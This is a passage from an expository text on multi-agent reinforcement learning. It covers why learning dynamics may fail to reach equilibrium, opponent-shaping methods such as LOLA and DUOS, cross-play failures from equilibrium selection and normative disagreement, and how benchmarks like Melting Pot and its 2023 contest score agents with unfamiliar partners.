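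Learning rules that don't use gradients can also fail to settle. In *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, Hart and Mas-Colell (2003) call a rule uncoupled if each player can respond to everyone's current strategies and to its own payoffs, but not to the other players' payoffs. Independent learning is uncoupled, and so is MADDPG, since each critic learns only from its own agent's rewards. Hart and Mas-Colell proved that no smooth, deterministic, uncoupled rule is guaranteed to converge to a Nash equilibrium in every game, even among games with only one equilibrium.

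In one published example, three players are arranged in a circle, and each has two actions and wants to choose differently from the next player. In the only equilibrium, everyone picks each action half the time. Player 1 must randomise so that player 3 is indifferent between its two actions, so player 1's equilibrium strategy depends on player 3's payoffs. A small change in those payoffs could move player 1's equilibrium probability of choosing one action from 50% to 51%. A learning rule that always converges would have to keep player 1 at 51% in the changed game. Since player 1 cannot see player 3's payoffs, the rule must also keep it at 51% in the original game, where it should return to 50%. The same argument applies to the other two players, so none of them corrects its own small deviations, and the equilibrium cannot be stable.

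Hart and Mas-Colell later showed, in *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium*, that randomness and memory can get around this result. If there is an equilibrium in which nobody randomises, players who experiment at random and remember the last two periods can be certain of eventually reaching one. They are essentially searching for it, and the guarantee does not limit how long the search takes.

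Even players who can see each other's payoffs may fail to settle. In *Nash, Conley, and Computation*, Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2022) proved that in some games, every continuous, deterministic rule that depends only on current strategies has starting points from which the players do not end up at an equilibrium. Their main example is a two-player game with three actions each, whose equilibria form a closed loop. A loop has a hole and the space of all possible strategies does not, so a continuous movement cannot carry the whole space onto the loop, just as a drumskin cannot be pulled onto its rim without tearing.

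Accepting approximate equilibria does not solve the problem. Milionis and colleagues extend the result to strategies from which no player could gain more than a small amount by changing strategy, up to about 0.09 when payoffs range from 0 to 1. This version holds for a whole region of similar games, not just one payoff table. Their theorems do not directly cover most deep reinforcement learning, which uses random samples and stored experience in its updates.

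Milionis and colleagues show that in games whose equilibria are all isolated points, a convergent learning rule does exist. It computes an equilibrium and moves towards it. But finding an equilibrium of a two-player game is PPAD-complete, meaning it is among the hardest of a class of problems that always have a solution but have no known efficient algorithm. A learning rule that quickly reached equilibrium in every game would itself be an efficient algorithm for this problem, so there is little reason to expect one.

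### Where learning does settle

Learning is much better behaved in potential games. These games have a single function, the potential, whose slope with respect to each agent's own choice equals the slope of that agent's payoff. An agent that adjusts its choice to follow the slope of its own payoff therefore also increases the potential, without having to know it. Mazumdar and colleagues show that gradient learning in potential games cannot cycle, and that if it converges, it almost surely reaches an equilibrium. Every game with a fully shared reward is a potential game, with the common reward as the potential.

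The basic coopetition game from the Samsung–Sony environment comes very close to being one. If firm i contributes a_i and has a share α_i of the joint bonus, consider the function

φ = 0.65·g + the sum over both firms of (20·ln(1 + a_i) − a_i)/α_i

where g is again the geometric mean of the contributions. The slope of each firm's payoff in its own contribution is exactly α_i times the slope of φ. Both firms therefore climb φ, though at different speeds, and φ has a single peak. The same is true with partly shared rewards, if each firm's α_i is increased by its interdependence weight times its partner's share. If agents with small learning rates fail to settle in that environment, the cause must be the trust rule, sampling noise or the algorithm, because the one-step payoffs do not produce cycles.

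Learning can settle on a bad outcome. The one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, is also a potential game, and selfish gradient learners reliably end up defecting in it.

A different guarantee applies to any game with a finite payoff table. An agent's regret is how much more it would have earned by always playing the best single action. Several simple algorithms make the average regret per round shrink towards zero whatever the other players do. If all players use them, the average pattern of play approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria. In such an equilibrium, each player receives a recommended action from a common signal, and nobody would gain by committing to one fixed action before seeing the recommendation. A correlated equilibrium is stricter, since nobody may gain by departing from a recommendation after seeing it. Hart and Mas-Colell note that some uncoupled rules also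 reach correlated equilibria.

In the Battle of the Sexes with payoffs of (10, 7) and (7, 10), the two players could toss a coin to decide where to meet. This is a correlated equilibrium that gives each of them 8.5 on average. But in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, the only coarse correlated equilibrium is mutual defection, so no-regret players still do badly.

The guarantee applies to play averaged over time. Milionis and colleagues stress that play can cycle or even be chaotic while its average converges. In the worked game at m = 0, players that took infinitely small steps would circle the equilibrium forever. Their average position would be exactly at the equilibrium, but if a tester stopped training and scored the final policies, those policies would be somewhere on the circle. The guarantee is also less useful in long games because the equivalent payoff table is so large. If a policy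 specifies one of five actions for each of 100 observations, the table has 5^100 rows.

### Learning that anticipates the partner's learning

An agent can also take its partner's learning into account. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) introduced one such method, LOLA. Researchers call the general idea opponent shaping, although the "opponent" may be a potential partner.

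An ordinary, or "naive", learner improves its return V₁(θ₁, θ₂), where θ₁ and θ₂ are the numbers that define the two agents' policies, and treats θ₂ as fixed. A LOLA agent instead improves the return it expects after its partner's next update, V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂). It assumes that the partner will take one gradient step of size η to raise its own return V₂. Since that step depends on θ₁, the agent can work out how a change in its own policy would alter what the partner learns. With a step size of δ, its update is

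δ·[∂V₁/∂θ₁ + η·(∂V₁/∂θ₂)·(∂²V₂/∂θ₁∂θ₂)]

The first term is the ordinary gradient. The second is the effect of the partner's policy on the agent's return, multiplied by the agent's effect on the partner's update.

In the worked game at m = 0, where no step size gave convergence, the LOLA updates are δ(y − ηx) for player 1 and δ(−x − ηy) for player 2. The new terms, −ηx and −ηy, pull the players inward, so they converge if δ is below 2η/(1 + η²), which is 0.8 when η = 0.5. LOLA uses the partner's payoffs, so it is not uncoupled and Hart and Mas-Colell's theorem does not apply to it.

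Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which each player gets −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the cooperator gets −3. Each policy consisted of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the opening move and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. They also used matching pennies, a zero-sum game in which one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. The table shows results from 50 training runs per setting, with both agents using the same method.

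| Method | Gradients | Dilemma: reward per round | Dilemma: tit-for-tat | Pennies: equilibrium play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Exact | −1.98 | 20.8% | 0% |
| LOLA | Exact | −1.06 | 81.0% | 98.8% |
| Naive | Sampled | −1.98 | 20.0% | 13.2% |
| LOLA | Sampled | −1.17 | 66.4% | 93.2% |

The naive learners failed even with exact gradients, so noise was not the main cause. LOLA made learning stable in matching pennies and led the agents to a better outcome in the dilemma. When a LOLA agent played a naive learner in the dilemma, it got −1.28 and its partner got −1.54. Both did better than naive learners do against each other, but the LOLA agent gained more.

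LOLA makes strong assumptions about the partner. The exact version needs the partner's policy parameters and payoffs, and it assumes that the partner is a naive learner with a known step size. An agent can instead estimate the policy from observed actions, but this led to less cooperation in the Coin Game, where taking a coin of the other agent's colour hurts that agent. About 80% of the coins that LOLA agents collected were their own colour when they used the exact policies, compared with about 60% when they used estimates. Agents that ignore colour would be expected to get 50%.

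When two LOLA agents meet, each wrongly assumes that the other is naive. *COLA* (2022) calls this behaviour "arrogant" and notes that LOLA agents can leave stable points where they should stay. COLA looks for a pair of mutually consistent updates. Stable Opponent Shaping, which *LOQA* (2024) summarises, blends LOLA with a more stable rule that has convergence guarantees. *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022) changes the form of the update, but the original version still needs the partner's parameters and payoffs.

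Other methods, such as M-FOS, avoid calculating the partner's update. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) explains that LOLA considers only the immediate effect on the partner and relies on derivatives that are very noisy when estimated from samples. M-FOS instead treats the whole learning process as a longer game, in which each move is a choice of policy for the next stretch of play. It can then learn by ordinary trial and error which sequence of policies leads the partner to learn something useful.

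Advantage Alignment changes the advantage that an agent learns from, which measures how much better an action is than the policy's average. In the formula from *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026), the agent multiplies its partner's advantage by a discounted sum of the agent's own past advantages, then adds the result to its own advantage. Suppose an action has an advantage of −1 for the agent and +1 for its partner. If the discounted sum is +2, the adjusted advantage is −1 + 2 = 1, and the agent learns to repeat the action. If the sum is −2, the adjusted advantage is −3, and the agent learns to avoid it. The method produces a form of reciprocity, and it works with more than two agents.

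In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) obtained cooperation without giving agents any model of how their partners learn. Their agents could remember all 100 rounds of a game. Each agent played half its games against another learner and half against a fixed policy drawn at random, without being told which. Across ten random seeds, the agents learned to cooperate in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. They ended up defecting if they trained only with other learners or were told whom they were facing.

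Weis and colleagues tested, in stages, an explanation of how agents learn to cooperate. Training with varied partners teaches an agent to adapt during a game. A second agent can exploit this by making cooperation the first agent's best response while giving little in return. When two agents that have learned to do this meet, each pushes the other towards cooperation. The method requires choosing a set of training partners instead of assuming a learning rule for the partner, and the experiments cover only one game.

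Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, went a step further and had a program learn the update rule itself. Their method, DUOS, trains a network to adjust an agent's policy after each match so as to maximise its return over a long series of matches. The methods differ in what they need to know about a partner while they are learning from it:

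| Method | Information about the partner |
|---|---|
| LOLA | Policy parameters or a model of them, payoffs, and an assumed learning rule |
| M-FOS | Its policy in simple matrix games, its rewards in the Coin Game |
| Advantage Alignment | Estimates of how much each action benefits it |
| Weis and colleagues' agents | The history of play |
| DUOS | The history of play |

Lee and colleagues ran DUOS for 50 matches of 20 rounds against a naive learner in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. By the end, the naive learner cooperated in 92.9% of rounds and DUOS in 16.4%. With payoffs of 3, 5, 0 and 1, the naive learner earned about 0.6 per round, less than the 1 it could secure by always defecting, while DUOS earned about 4.4. When they replayed each series with DUOS fixed at its final policy from the first match, the naive learner cooperated in only 14.1% of rounds. Its earlier cooperation therefore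 came from the way DUOS's policy changed over time, not from the final policy alone. Two copies of DUOS cooperated with each other in 99.8% of the final rounds.

In tournaments across five games, DUOS had the highest average score of the four methods that played them all, but it came first only in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In Chicken, DUOS often crashed against M-FOS and another shaping method, SHAPER, because neither side yielded. In the Coin Game, the only one of the five played on a map, the rule that DUOS learned was almost identical to an ordinary policy gradient and did not shape its partners. Lee and colleagues tried to reproduce each rival method's published results before including it, and they excluded Advantage Alignment and LOQA because those results did not reproduce.

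## Why do agents trained separately fail with each other?

Agents can reach an equilibrium in training and still fail with new partners. Mixed-motive games usually have many equilibria, and a policy that is a best response in one can do badly in another. Equilibrium selection refers to which equilibrium the agents reach. Agents that train together settle on one jointly, often because of their random starting points. Agents that train separately may therefore settle on different equilibria, and the mismatch appears only when they are paired.

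### What the folk theorem allows

Under the folk theorem, patient players in a repeated game can sustain almost any average payoffs that give each player more than the others could limit it to. They do so by threatening to punish anyone who departs from the expected play. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 3, 5, 0 and 1, each player can threaten to defect forever, which would leave the other with at most 1 per round.

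This threat can sustain lopsided patterns as well as mutual cooperation. Suppose that in every five rounds player 1 defects three times and cooperates twice, while player 2 always cooperates. Player 1 averages 4.2 per round and player 2 averages 1.2. Player 2 would prefer the 3 it would get from mutual cooperation, but if it rejects this pattern it gets only 1. The same pattern with the roles swapped is also an equilibrium.

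How patient players must be to sustain cooperation depends on how defection is punished. If both cooperate until the first defection and then defect forever, a defector gets 5 once and 1 in every later round. Cooperation is worth at least as much as defection if the discount factor γ is at least 1/2. At γ = 0.4, cooperating is worth 5.0 and defecting 5.67, while at γ = 0.6 the values are 7.5 and 6.5. Tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move, punishes less, so a player can profit by alternating between defection and cooperation unless γ is at least 2/3. Policies with no memory cannot punish, so they can sustain only mutual defection. Garrido-Merchán points out in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) that a reported cooperation rate therefore depends on the discount factor and the agents' memory at least as much as on the learning algorithm.

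One-shot games can have many equilibria too. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) uses the Bargaining Table, a game in which two players simultaneously assign each of several disks to one player or the other. If they agree on a disk, the player they assigned it to gets its value, and if they disagree, both lose 20% of that value. Every complete agreement is an equilibrium, so a game with ten disks has 1,024 such equilibria. Two agents that each picked one at random would, on average, disagree on half the disks and together earn 30% of what they would earn by agreeing on all of them.

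### A worked cross-play gap

Suppose two agents must each choose A or B. If both choose A, player 1 gets 3 and player 2 gets 2. If both choose B, the payoffs are reversed, and if they differ, both get nothing. A pair that trains together learns to match, so self-play averages 2.5 per agent whichever option the pair settles on. If half the training runs settle on each option, player 1 from one run and player 2 from another match only half the time. Cross-play then averages 1.25 per agent, the same as if each agent chose by tossing a coin.

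The gap depends on how the runs are divided. If a share p of them settles on A, the chance of a match is p² + (1 − p)².

| Share of runs that settle on A | Self-play average | Cross-play average |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 90% | 2.5 | 2.05 |
| 75% | 2.5 | 1.56 |
| 50% | 2.5 | 1.25 |

A benchmark that reports only self-play would give all four sets of runs the same score. The cross-play average can also hide agents that do poorly with most partners. In the 90% row, an agent from a run that settled on A averages 2.25 across partners, while an agent from one of the rare B runs averages about 0.25.

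Uneven splits like this occur in practice. *ConventionPlay* (2026) describes a matrix game in which some conventions are harder to discover than others. Self-play produced many agents that used the easiest convention and very few that used the hardest. A new agent that trains with this population gets little practice with the rare conventions. The proposed correction uses a cross-play matrix, a table of how well each agent does with every other, to group agents that work well together. It then balances the groups in training.

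Agents can also match by sharing an arbitrary convention. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a version of this game with 12 pairings of language models. Eleven pairings coordinated mostly or entirely on the first player's preferred option, whichever model was the first player. That option was also listed first, so the models may have followed the list order.

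### Disagreement about what is fair

*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov et al., 2021) argues that research on cooperation has mostly used environments that hide this problem, such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, where agents that want to cooperate all want the same outcome. In what the paper calls a bargaining problem, several equilibria cannot be improved for everyone at once, and the players disagree about which is best.

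The game with (3, 2) and (2, 3) is a bargaining problem, but a symmetric one. As in the Battle of the Sexes, a shared coin toss would settle it fairly. An asymmetric version, in which the options pay (4, 1) and (2, 2), has no such obvious answer. Each of three reasonable measures of welfare favours a different outcome:

| Measure | Both choose the first option: (4, 1) | Both choose the second: (2, 2) | Shared coin toss: (3, 1.5) |
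|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of payoffs | **5** | 4 | 4.5 |
| Smaller payoff | 1 | **2** | 1.5 |
| Product of payoffs | 4 | 4 | **4.5** |

Two developers could each train a cooperative agent in good faith but choose different measures of joint welfare. Stastny and colleagues call this normative disagreement. Even so, not every outcome is defensible. If two players had to choose between payoffs of (15, 10) and (1, 11), no measure that treated them alike would favour the second.

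To test the argument, they compared two environments that have one obvious cooperative outcome with two that do not. The first two were the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game. The others were a repeated version of the (4, 1)/(2, 2) game and an asymmetric Coin Game. In the asymmetric Coin Game, two coins appear at once: a shared coin that both players must step on together, and a private coin that only one player can collect. The total reward is highest if the players take only shared coins, but these benefit one player more. A fairer arrangement lets the other player sometimes take a private coin.

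Some agents learned with LOLA, which anticipates the partner's learning, and others with a form of approximate Markov tit-for-tat (amTFT). An amTFT agent learns a cooperative policy that maximises a chosen welfare measure and a punishment policy that minimises its partner's reward. It switches to punishment when it detects a defection. For some amTFT agents, the welfare measure was the sum of rewards, and for others it was that sum minus a penalty for inequality.

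In the Prisoner's Dilemma, LOLA agents from different runs all cooperated with each other. An earlier working draft, Stastny, Treutlein and colleagues, in *Multi-agent learning in mixed-motive coordination problems*, gives the average payoffs per round for the (4, 1)/(2, 2) game, with 40 training runs:

| Agents | Test | Player 1 | Player 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LOLA | Self-play | 2.69 | 1.34 |
| LOLA | Cross-play | 1.30 | 0.70 |
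| amTFT, both maximise the sum | Self-play | 3.97 | 1.01 |
| amTFT, both maximise the sum | Cross-play | 3.87 | 0.97 |
| amTFT, both penalise inequality | Self-play and cross-play | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| amTFT, different measures | Cross-play | 0.00 | 0.00 |

We can calculate how often the agents matched from these averages, because half of player 1's payoff plus all of player 2's equals 3 when they match and 0 when they differ. The LOLA agents matched in about 90% of rounds in self-play and 45% in cross-play. In self-play, most LOLA pairs had settled on always choosing the first option, always choosing the second, or alternating. The amTFT agents lost almost none of their payoff in cross-play when they had the same welfare measure, but all of it when they had different ones.

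The amTFT agents in this game did not punish each other. Each simply kept choosing its own option, and the algorithm did not count the other's choice as a defection. In the asymmetric Coin Game, amTFT agents did mistake disagreement for defection and punished partners that were following a different idea of fairness. Stastny and colleagues score these pairings so that 1 is the best possible result on at least one of the two measures and 0 is complete failure:

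| Player 1's measure | Player 2 maximises the sum | Player 2 penalises inequality | Player 2 accepts either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises the sum | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| Penalises inequality | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Accepts either | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

Disagreement is disastrous only when player 2 cares about inequality and player 1 cares only about the sum of their rewards. This makes sense if player 1 benefits more from shared coins. Player 2 then takes some private coins to reduce the inequality, and player 1 punishes this as defection. With the measures swapped, player 1 would tolerate private coins, but player 2 never takes any, so there is nothing to punish.

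The experiments show that this failure can happen, but they are weak evidence of how often it would. The researchers chose the two measures partly because they were easy to optimise. They also discarded some training runs, including matrix game runs in which the agents aimed for the highest sum but learned the equal outcome. In the asymmetric Coin Game, nearly all the LOLA agents learned similar, fairly equal policies, so pairing agents with supposedly different measures made little extra difference.

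### The price of flexibility

Stastny and colleagues tested a remedy, shown in the last row and column of the table above. A flexible amTFT agent starts with one welfare measure from a set it accepts. If its partner's behaviour fits another measure in the set, the agent picks again at random from the set. It punishes only behaviour that fits none of them. Making player 1 flexible raises the worst score from 0.12 to 0.91, and making player 2 flexible instead raises it to 0.69.

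Being flexible can lower an agent's payoff, as in the (4, 1)/(2, 2) game. If both agents accept either measure and choose between them at random, they average (3, 1.5). Player 1 can then raise its payoff to 4 by insisting on the highest sum, and player 2 can raise its own to 2 by insisting on equality. If both insist, both get nothing. Deciding how flexible to be is therefore another bargaining problem. Agents with identical interests avoid this problem because they lose nothing by accepting any workable convention.

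Better algorithms cannot fully remove this trade-off. When each agent plays for the equilibrium it prefers, neither earns more than it would by giving in, because giving in is a best response to the other agent's choice. An agent that always avoids this conflict must sometimes give in, and a partner that never does can exploit that. In a similar game in *Noncooperative Human-AI Agent Dynamics* (2026), one type of agent kept choosing its preferred option even while earning nothing. Every learning agent gave in to it, but two agents of this type would never earn anything against each other.

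An algorithm can instead steer every run towards the same kind of equilibrium. The method in *Phi-Actor-Critic* (2026) favours balanced outcomes in Chicken by reducing the difference between the agents' regrets. If it reliably produced such outcomes, agents from separate runs might work well together. They could still clash with agents whose developers defined balance differently.

### When agents agree on the goal but fear the risk

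Both agents in a Stag Hunt do best in the same equilibrium, but reaching it is risky. In one version, two agents that hunt stag get 4 each, an agent that hunts stag alone gets nothing, and an agent that hunts hare always gets 2. Hunting stag is better on average only if the partner does so more than half the time. If hunting hare gave 3, the partner would have to hunt stag more than three-quarters of the time.

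If half the training runs settled on stag and half on hare, agents would average 3 each in self-play and 2 in cross-play. Developers could avoid this loss by agreeing in advance to train for stag. Unlike in a bargaining problem, nobody would have to accept a less favourable equilibrium.

*Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Gonzales, Horwitz and colleagues, 2026) tested whether risk-averse training makes agents less dependent on their partners, using a Stag Hunt with the payoffs above on a 9 × 9 grid. The training algorithm gives extra weight to the possibility that the partner will behave badly, and a setting controls how much. In self-play, the least risk-averse pairs hunted stag and earned a team return of about 60, while the most risk-averse pairs hunted hare and earned about 20.

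The researchers then replaced some of the partner's moves with a fixed action and ran 200 tests at each error rate. The hare hunters kept most of their return, while the stag hunters' return fell sharply. But each result is a fraction of that pair's return without errors, so keeping a larger fraction does not mean earning more. A stag pair would have to lose two-thirds of its return before it did worse than the hare pair.

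Apart from the errors, the partner in this test was the one the agent had trained with. Gonzales and colleagues paired agents from different algorithms only in Overcooked, a game in which two cooks prepare and deliver soup. Agents with moderate risk aversion received two to three times as much reward as their partners, which were trained to play a Nash equilibrium at each step. Deliveries reward the whole team, so the difference probably comes from the extra rewards for steps such as loading the pot. The difference does not show that these pairs delivered more soup.

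### Training for unfamiliar partners

Zero-shot coordination is the ability to work with a new partner without practice. In the standard test, as *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) describes it, developers agree on a learning rule but not on random seeds, train their agents separately and then pair them. Most of this research concerns fully cooperative tasks, where agents can fail simply because a new partner leads them into unfamiliar situations. *OvercookedV2* (2025) reports that in one kitchen layout, some pairs of separately trained agents failed completely, although all the agents did well in self-play. In two other layouts, agents trained from more varied starting situations never failed completely with one another.

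In *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, Jha, Carvalho and Liang (2025) trained agents with a single partner across a huge number of generated environments. These agents worked better with new partners, including people, than agents from competing methods. This training can teach an agent to keep out of its partner's way, but it gives the agent no reason to accept (2, 2) over (4, 1).

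Agents trained separately do not always do worse together. In the driving simulations of *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026), agents from five training runs did about as well with agents from other runs as with those from their own. But five runs may be too few to reveal a rare convention. If one run in ten produced incompatible drivers, there would be a 59% chance that none of the five did.

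Success with other agents does not guarantee success in self-play either. In Lee and colleagues' tournaments, SHAPER scored highest of five methods in the Coin Game when playing against the other methods and lowest when playing against a copy of itself. DUOS, the method that learns its own update rule, cooperated in the Prisoner's Dilemma even when the two copies came from different training runs, but that game has only one obvious way to cooperate. A cross-play test in a bargaining game would be harder to pass, whether the partners came from other runs of the same algorithm or from a background population chosen by the benchmark's designers.

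## What should be scored, and with which partners?

Anyone who runs a cross-play test must choose which number to record and which partners to include. Either choice can determine the winner, even in ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 3, 5, 1 and 0. The table shows what three fixed policies earn with each kind of partner.

| Policy | With a cooperator | With tit-for-tat | With a defector | Total |
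|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 30 | 30 | 0 | 60 |
| Tit-for-tat | 30 | 30 | 9 | 69 |
| Always defect | 50 | 14 | 10 | **74** |

The defector comes first when there is one partner of each kind. If the tester adds a second tit-for-tat partner but keeps the same policies and rules, the totals become 90, 99 and 88, so tit-for-tat comes first and the defector last.

With c unconditional cooperators, t tit-for-tat players and d defectors as partners, tit-for-tat outscores a defector if 16t > 20c + d. Each defecting partner makes little difference, because tit-for-tat earns 9 against it and a defector earns 10. The result depends mostly on whether tit-for-tat partners outnumber cooperators by more than about five to four.

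### What each score rewards

Changing the scoring measure can also change the winner. This table shows only one partner of each kind, with the best result on each measure in bold.

| Score | Always cooperate | Tit-for-tat | Always defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own return | 60 | 69 | **74** |
| Total welfare (own return plus partners') | **170** | 143 | 93 |
| Equality, averaged over the three matches | 0.83 | **0.96** | 0.80 |
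| Loss to a best-responding partner | 30 | 3 | **0** |
| Gap to the equilibrium policy's return | −19% | −7% | **0%** |

The defector has the highest own return because it takes 50 from a partner that never retaliates. It is still a bad policy, since two defectors earn 10 each in a match where both could have earned 30. The unconditional cooperator has the highest total welfare, even though it earns nothing against a defector, because the total includes the defector's 50. Reporting a policy's own return and its partners' return separately is more informative. The defector earns 5 more than tit-for-tat, but its partners earn 55 less (19 in total, compared with 74 for tit-for-tat's partners).

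The equality score comes from Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*. For m players with returns r, it is

equality = 1 − (sum of |r_i − r_j| over all i and j) / (2m · sum of r_i)

Two defectors get a perfect 1, because they are equally badly off. The formula also counts negative returns as zero, so returns of 10, 10 and −500 score the same as 10, 10 and 0. (The paper gives 0 as the score when one player has everything, but the formula gives 1/m, which is 0.5 for a pair.)

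Sustainability applies only to games with a resource to protect. Pérolat and colleagues, in their work on common-pool resources, measured it by the average time at which agents collect their rewards. Suppose five agents share the stock of 100 units that doubles after each harvest, and play for ten rounds. If each agent takes 10 per round, it earns 100, and its average collection time is 5.5. If all five wait until the last round and then divide the 100 units, the average time is 10, the highest possible, but each earns only 20. They would also earn 20 each by emptying the stock in the first round, which gives the lowest possible score, 1.

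The loss to a best-responding partner is how much an agent's return falls when it plays a partner that has learned to do as well as possible against it, rather than a copy of itself. The best reply to tit-for-tat is to cooperate for nine rounds and defect in the tenth, which reduces tit-for-tat's return from 30 to 27. An unconditional cooperator's return falls from 30 to 0. The defector earns 10 in both cases, so its loss is zero, but only because its return against a copy of itself is already low.

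In a two-player zero-sum game, the partner that maximises its own return is also the one that does the most harm. In a mixed-motive game, testing against a self-interested partner is different from testing against a harmful one. Against the partner that harms each policy most, tit-for-tat earns 9 and the defector earns 10, so the defector is the safest. Against a partner that maximises its own return, tit-for-tat earns 27 and the defector still earns 10, so tit-for-tat is much better. The other policy earns 0 in both tests. A benchmark that reports "worst-case" performance needs to specify which partner it used.

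The last row compares each policy with a computed reference. If both players know the game ends after ten rounds, the only equilibrium outcome is defection throughout, so always defecting matches the reference exactly. This score therefore rewards an agent for producing the outcome both players would most like to avoid.

### Melting Pot's protocol

Melting Pot, a suite of test environments from DeepMind, standardises the choice of partners. Its designers call the map, objects and physical rules a substrate. A substrate becomes a scenario when they add a background population of bots that the tested agents have never met. The tested agents are the focal population. The protocol has three steps:

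1. Researchers train a population of agents on the substrate, with any method and as much practice as they like. They have no access to the bots.
2. For each test, the program fills some of the player slots with policies drawn at random from the focal population and the rest with bots.
3. The agents play without further training. The score is the focal per-capita return, which is the average return of the focal players, leaving out the bots.

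*Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets et al., 2022) explains that the suite needs a score that works in every substrate, which rules out the total return of all players because it is always zero in a zero-sum game. The paper recommends the bots' average return, and how equal their returns are, as secondary measures.

A scenario is in resident mode if focal players outnumber bots and in visitor mode if bots outnumber focal players. Resident mode tests whether a group can keep cooperating when a few strangers join it, and visitor mode often tests whether an agent can fit in with an established convention. In the first version of the suite, a third test called universalisation copied a single focal policy into every slot. Leibo and colleagues compare the problem to that of a self-driving car company that does not know whether its cars will be a small minority on the road or most of the traffic.

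An example with eight players shows why both modes are needed. Suppose every pair plays the ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma and the bots always cooperate.

| Test | Focal cooperators, average return | Focal defectors, average return |
|---|---|---|
| Visitor: 1 focal player, 7 bots | 210 | 350 |
| Resident: 7 focal players, 1 bot | 210 | 110 |
| Universalisation: 8 copies | 210 | 70 |

Defectors score highest as visitors and lowest as residents. Averaging the first two rows still puts them ahead of cooperators, 230 to 210, because a visiting defector gains so much from seven bots that never retaliate. Including the third row puts the cooperators ahead, 210 to 177. The defectors' lead would also disappear if the bots stopped cooperating with players that defect.

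Drawing each player independently also penalises groups with a fixed division of labour. Suppose seven agents learn to play Clean Up as three specialist cleaners and four apple pickers. If the program draws seven players from this group, with repeats allowed, it has a 36% chance of drawing fewer than three cleaners, which is too few for any apples to grow in the version of the game that Guo and colleagues tested. Leibo and colleagues chose independent draws because they want agents that take on whatever role is needed. This rule is less suitable for evaluating a team whose developer will always deploy the same members together.

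The bots are trained agents. A designer decides how a bot should behave and rewards it for events in the program that produce this behaviour, because learning from these rewards is easier than learning from the ordinary score. For more complicated behaviour, the designer trains several simple skills and writes a short script that switches between them. One Clean Up bot, for example, cleans only while other players are cleaning. The designer then runs 10 to 30 episodes with other bots and rejects any bot that does not behave as intended.

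### What the baseline agents scored

The first release had over 80 scenarios on 21 substrates. Leibo and colleagues tested three learning algorithms, each in a selfish version that maximised its own return and a prosocial version that maximised the group's average. The prosocial agents did worse overall. In the Stag Hunt and a version of the Battle of the Sexes, the prosocial versions of two algorithms earned about as much in self-play as the selfish versions, but when they played with the bots, their scores were closer to those of random play. They had trained only with cooperative partners, so defectors could exploit them. In Clean Up, however, only the prosocial agents did significantly better than random. The bots usually earned more when they played with prosocial agents, but the main score doesn't include this benefit.

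Melting Pot 2.0 expanded the suite to more than 50 substrates and 250 scenarios. Agapiou and colleagues again found that selfish agents did better overall, but that only prosocial agents made real progress in Clean Up. Agents scored close to random in several groups of substrates, including the cooking games.

The published scores need careful reading because they are rescaled so that the worst agent in each scenario gets 0 and the best gets 1. To set the ends of the scale, the researchers included an agent that acts at random and an "exploiter", which trains directly on the test scenario to maximise its own return. But the exploiter did no better than random in 16 scenarios, and the researchers found a stronger replacement in only five of these. In the other 11, the top of the scale may be far below what a good agent could achieve, which would make ordinary agents look better than they are.

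The bottom of the scale can also mislead. In Coins, random play has a large negative return because agents keep taking each other's coins. Suppose random play earns −100, two groups of defectors earn −5 and 0, and cooperators would earn 100. If no tested agent cooperates, the scale runs from −100 to 0, and the defectors score 0.95 and 1. Similarly, in the published results, every trained agent seemed to do well in Coins although none had learned to cooperate. In one cooking scenario, the random agent beat all the others because it stayed out of the way of competent bots while the trained agents interfered with them.

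### The 2023 contest

*Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) reports on a public competition that used four of the substrates: Clean Up, a Prisoner's Dilemma arena, a territory game and Allelopathic Harvest. In Allelopathic Harvest, players benefit from planting the same colour of berry but prefer different colours. The final ranking used 51 hidden scenarios, and 8 of the 23 teams in the final beat the best published baseline.

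The winning entry used hand-written rules for each substrate instead of a learned policy. It could tell focal players from bots, avoid places where others might zap it, and search for the shortest path to its goals. The organisers had assumed that trained agents would not exploit the difference between focal players and bots, and they had not planned for hand-written agents. In one recorded episode of the territory game, two focal agents removed the only bot and then shared its land.

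This strategy fits the scoring rule. The organisers defined cooperative intelligence as achieving goals "in ways that also promote social welfare", but ranked entries by focal per-capita return alone. Under that rule, a team loses no points for removing a bot, however much the bot would have earned. Trivedi and colleagues found that teams with high focal returns often left the bots with low ones, especially when the teams' policies were hand-written. They concluded that future contests should use several measures of welfare.

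The top two teams also did very well in a few substrates and badly in others, which an average can hide. The organisers would now rank entries in each substrate separately. They suspect that the hidden scenarios were too similar to the public ones. The final test was also not completely new to the teams. Twelve of its 51 hidden scenarios had appeared in a ten-day practice round, in which teams saw their scores and could revise their entries, although they never saw the bots' code.

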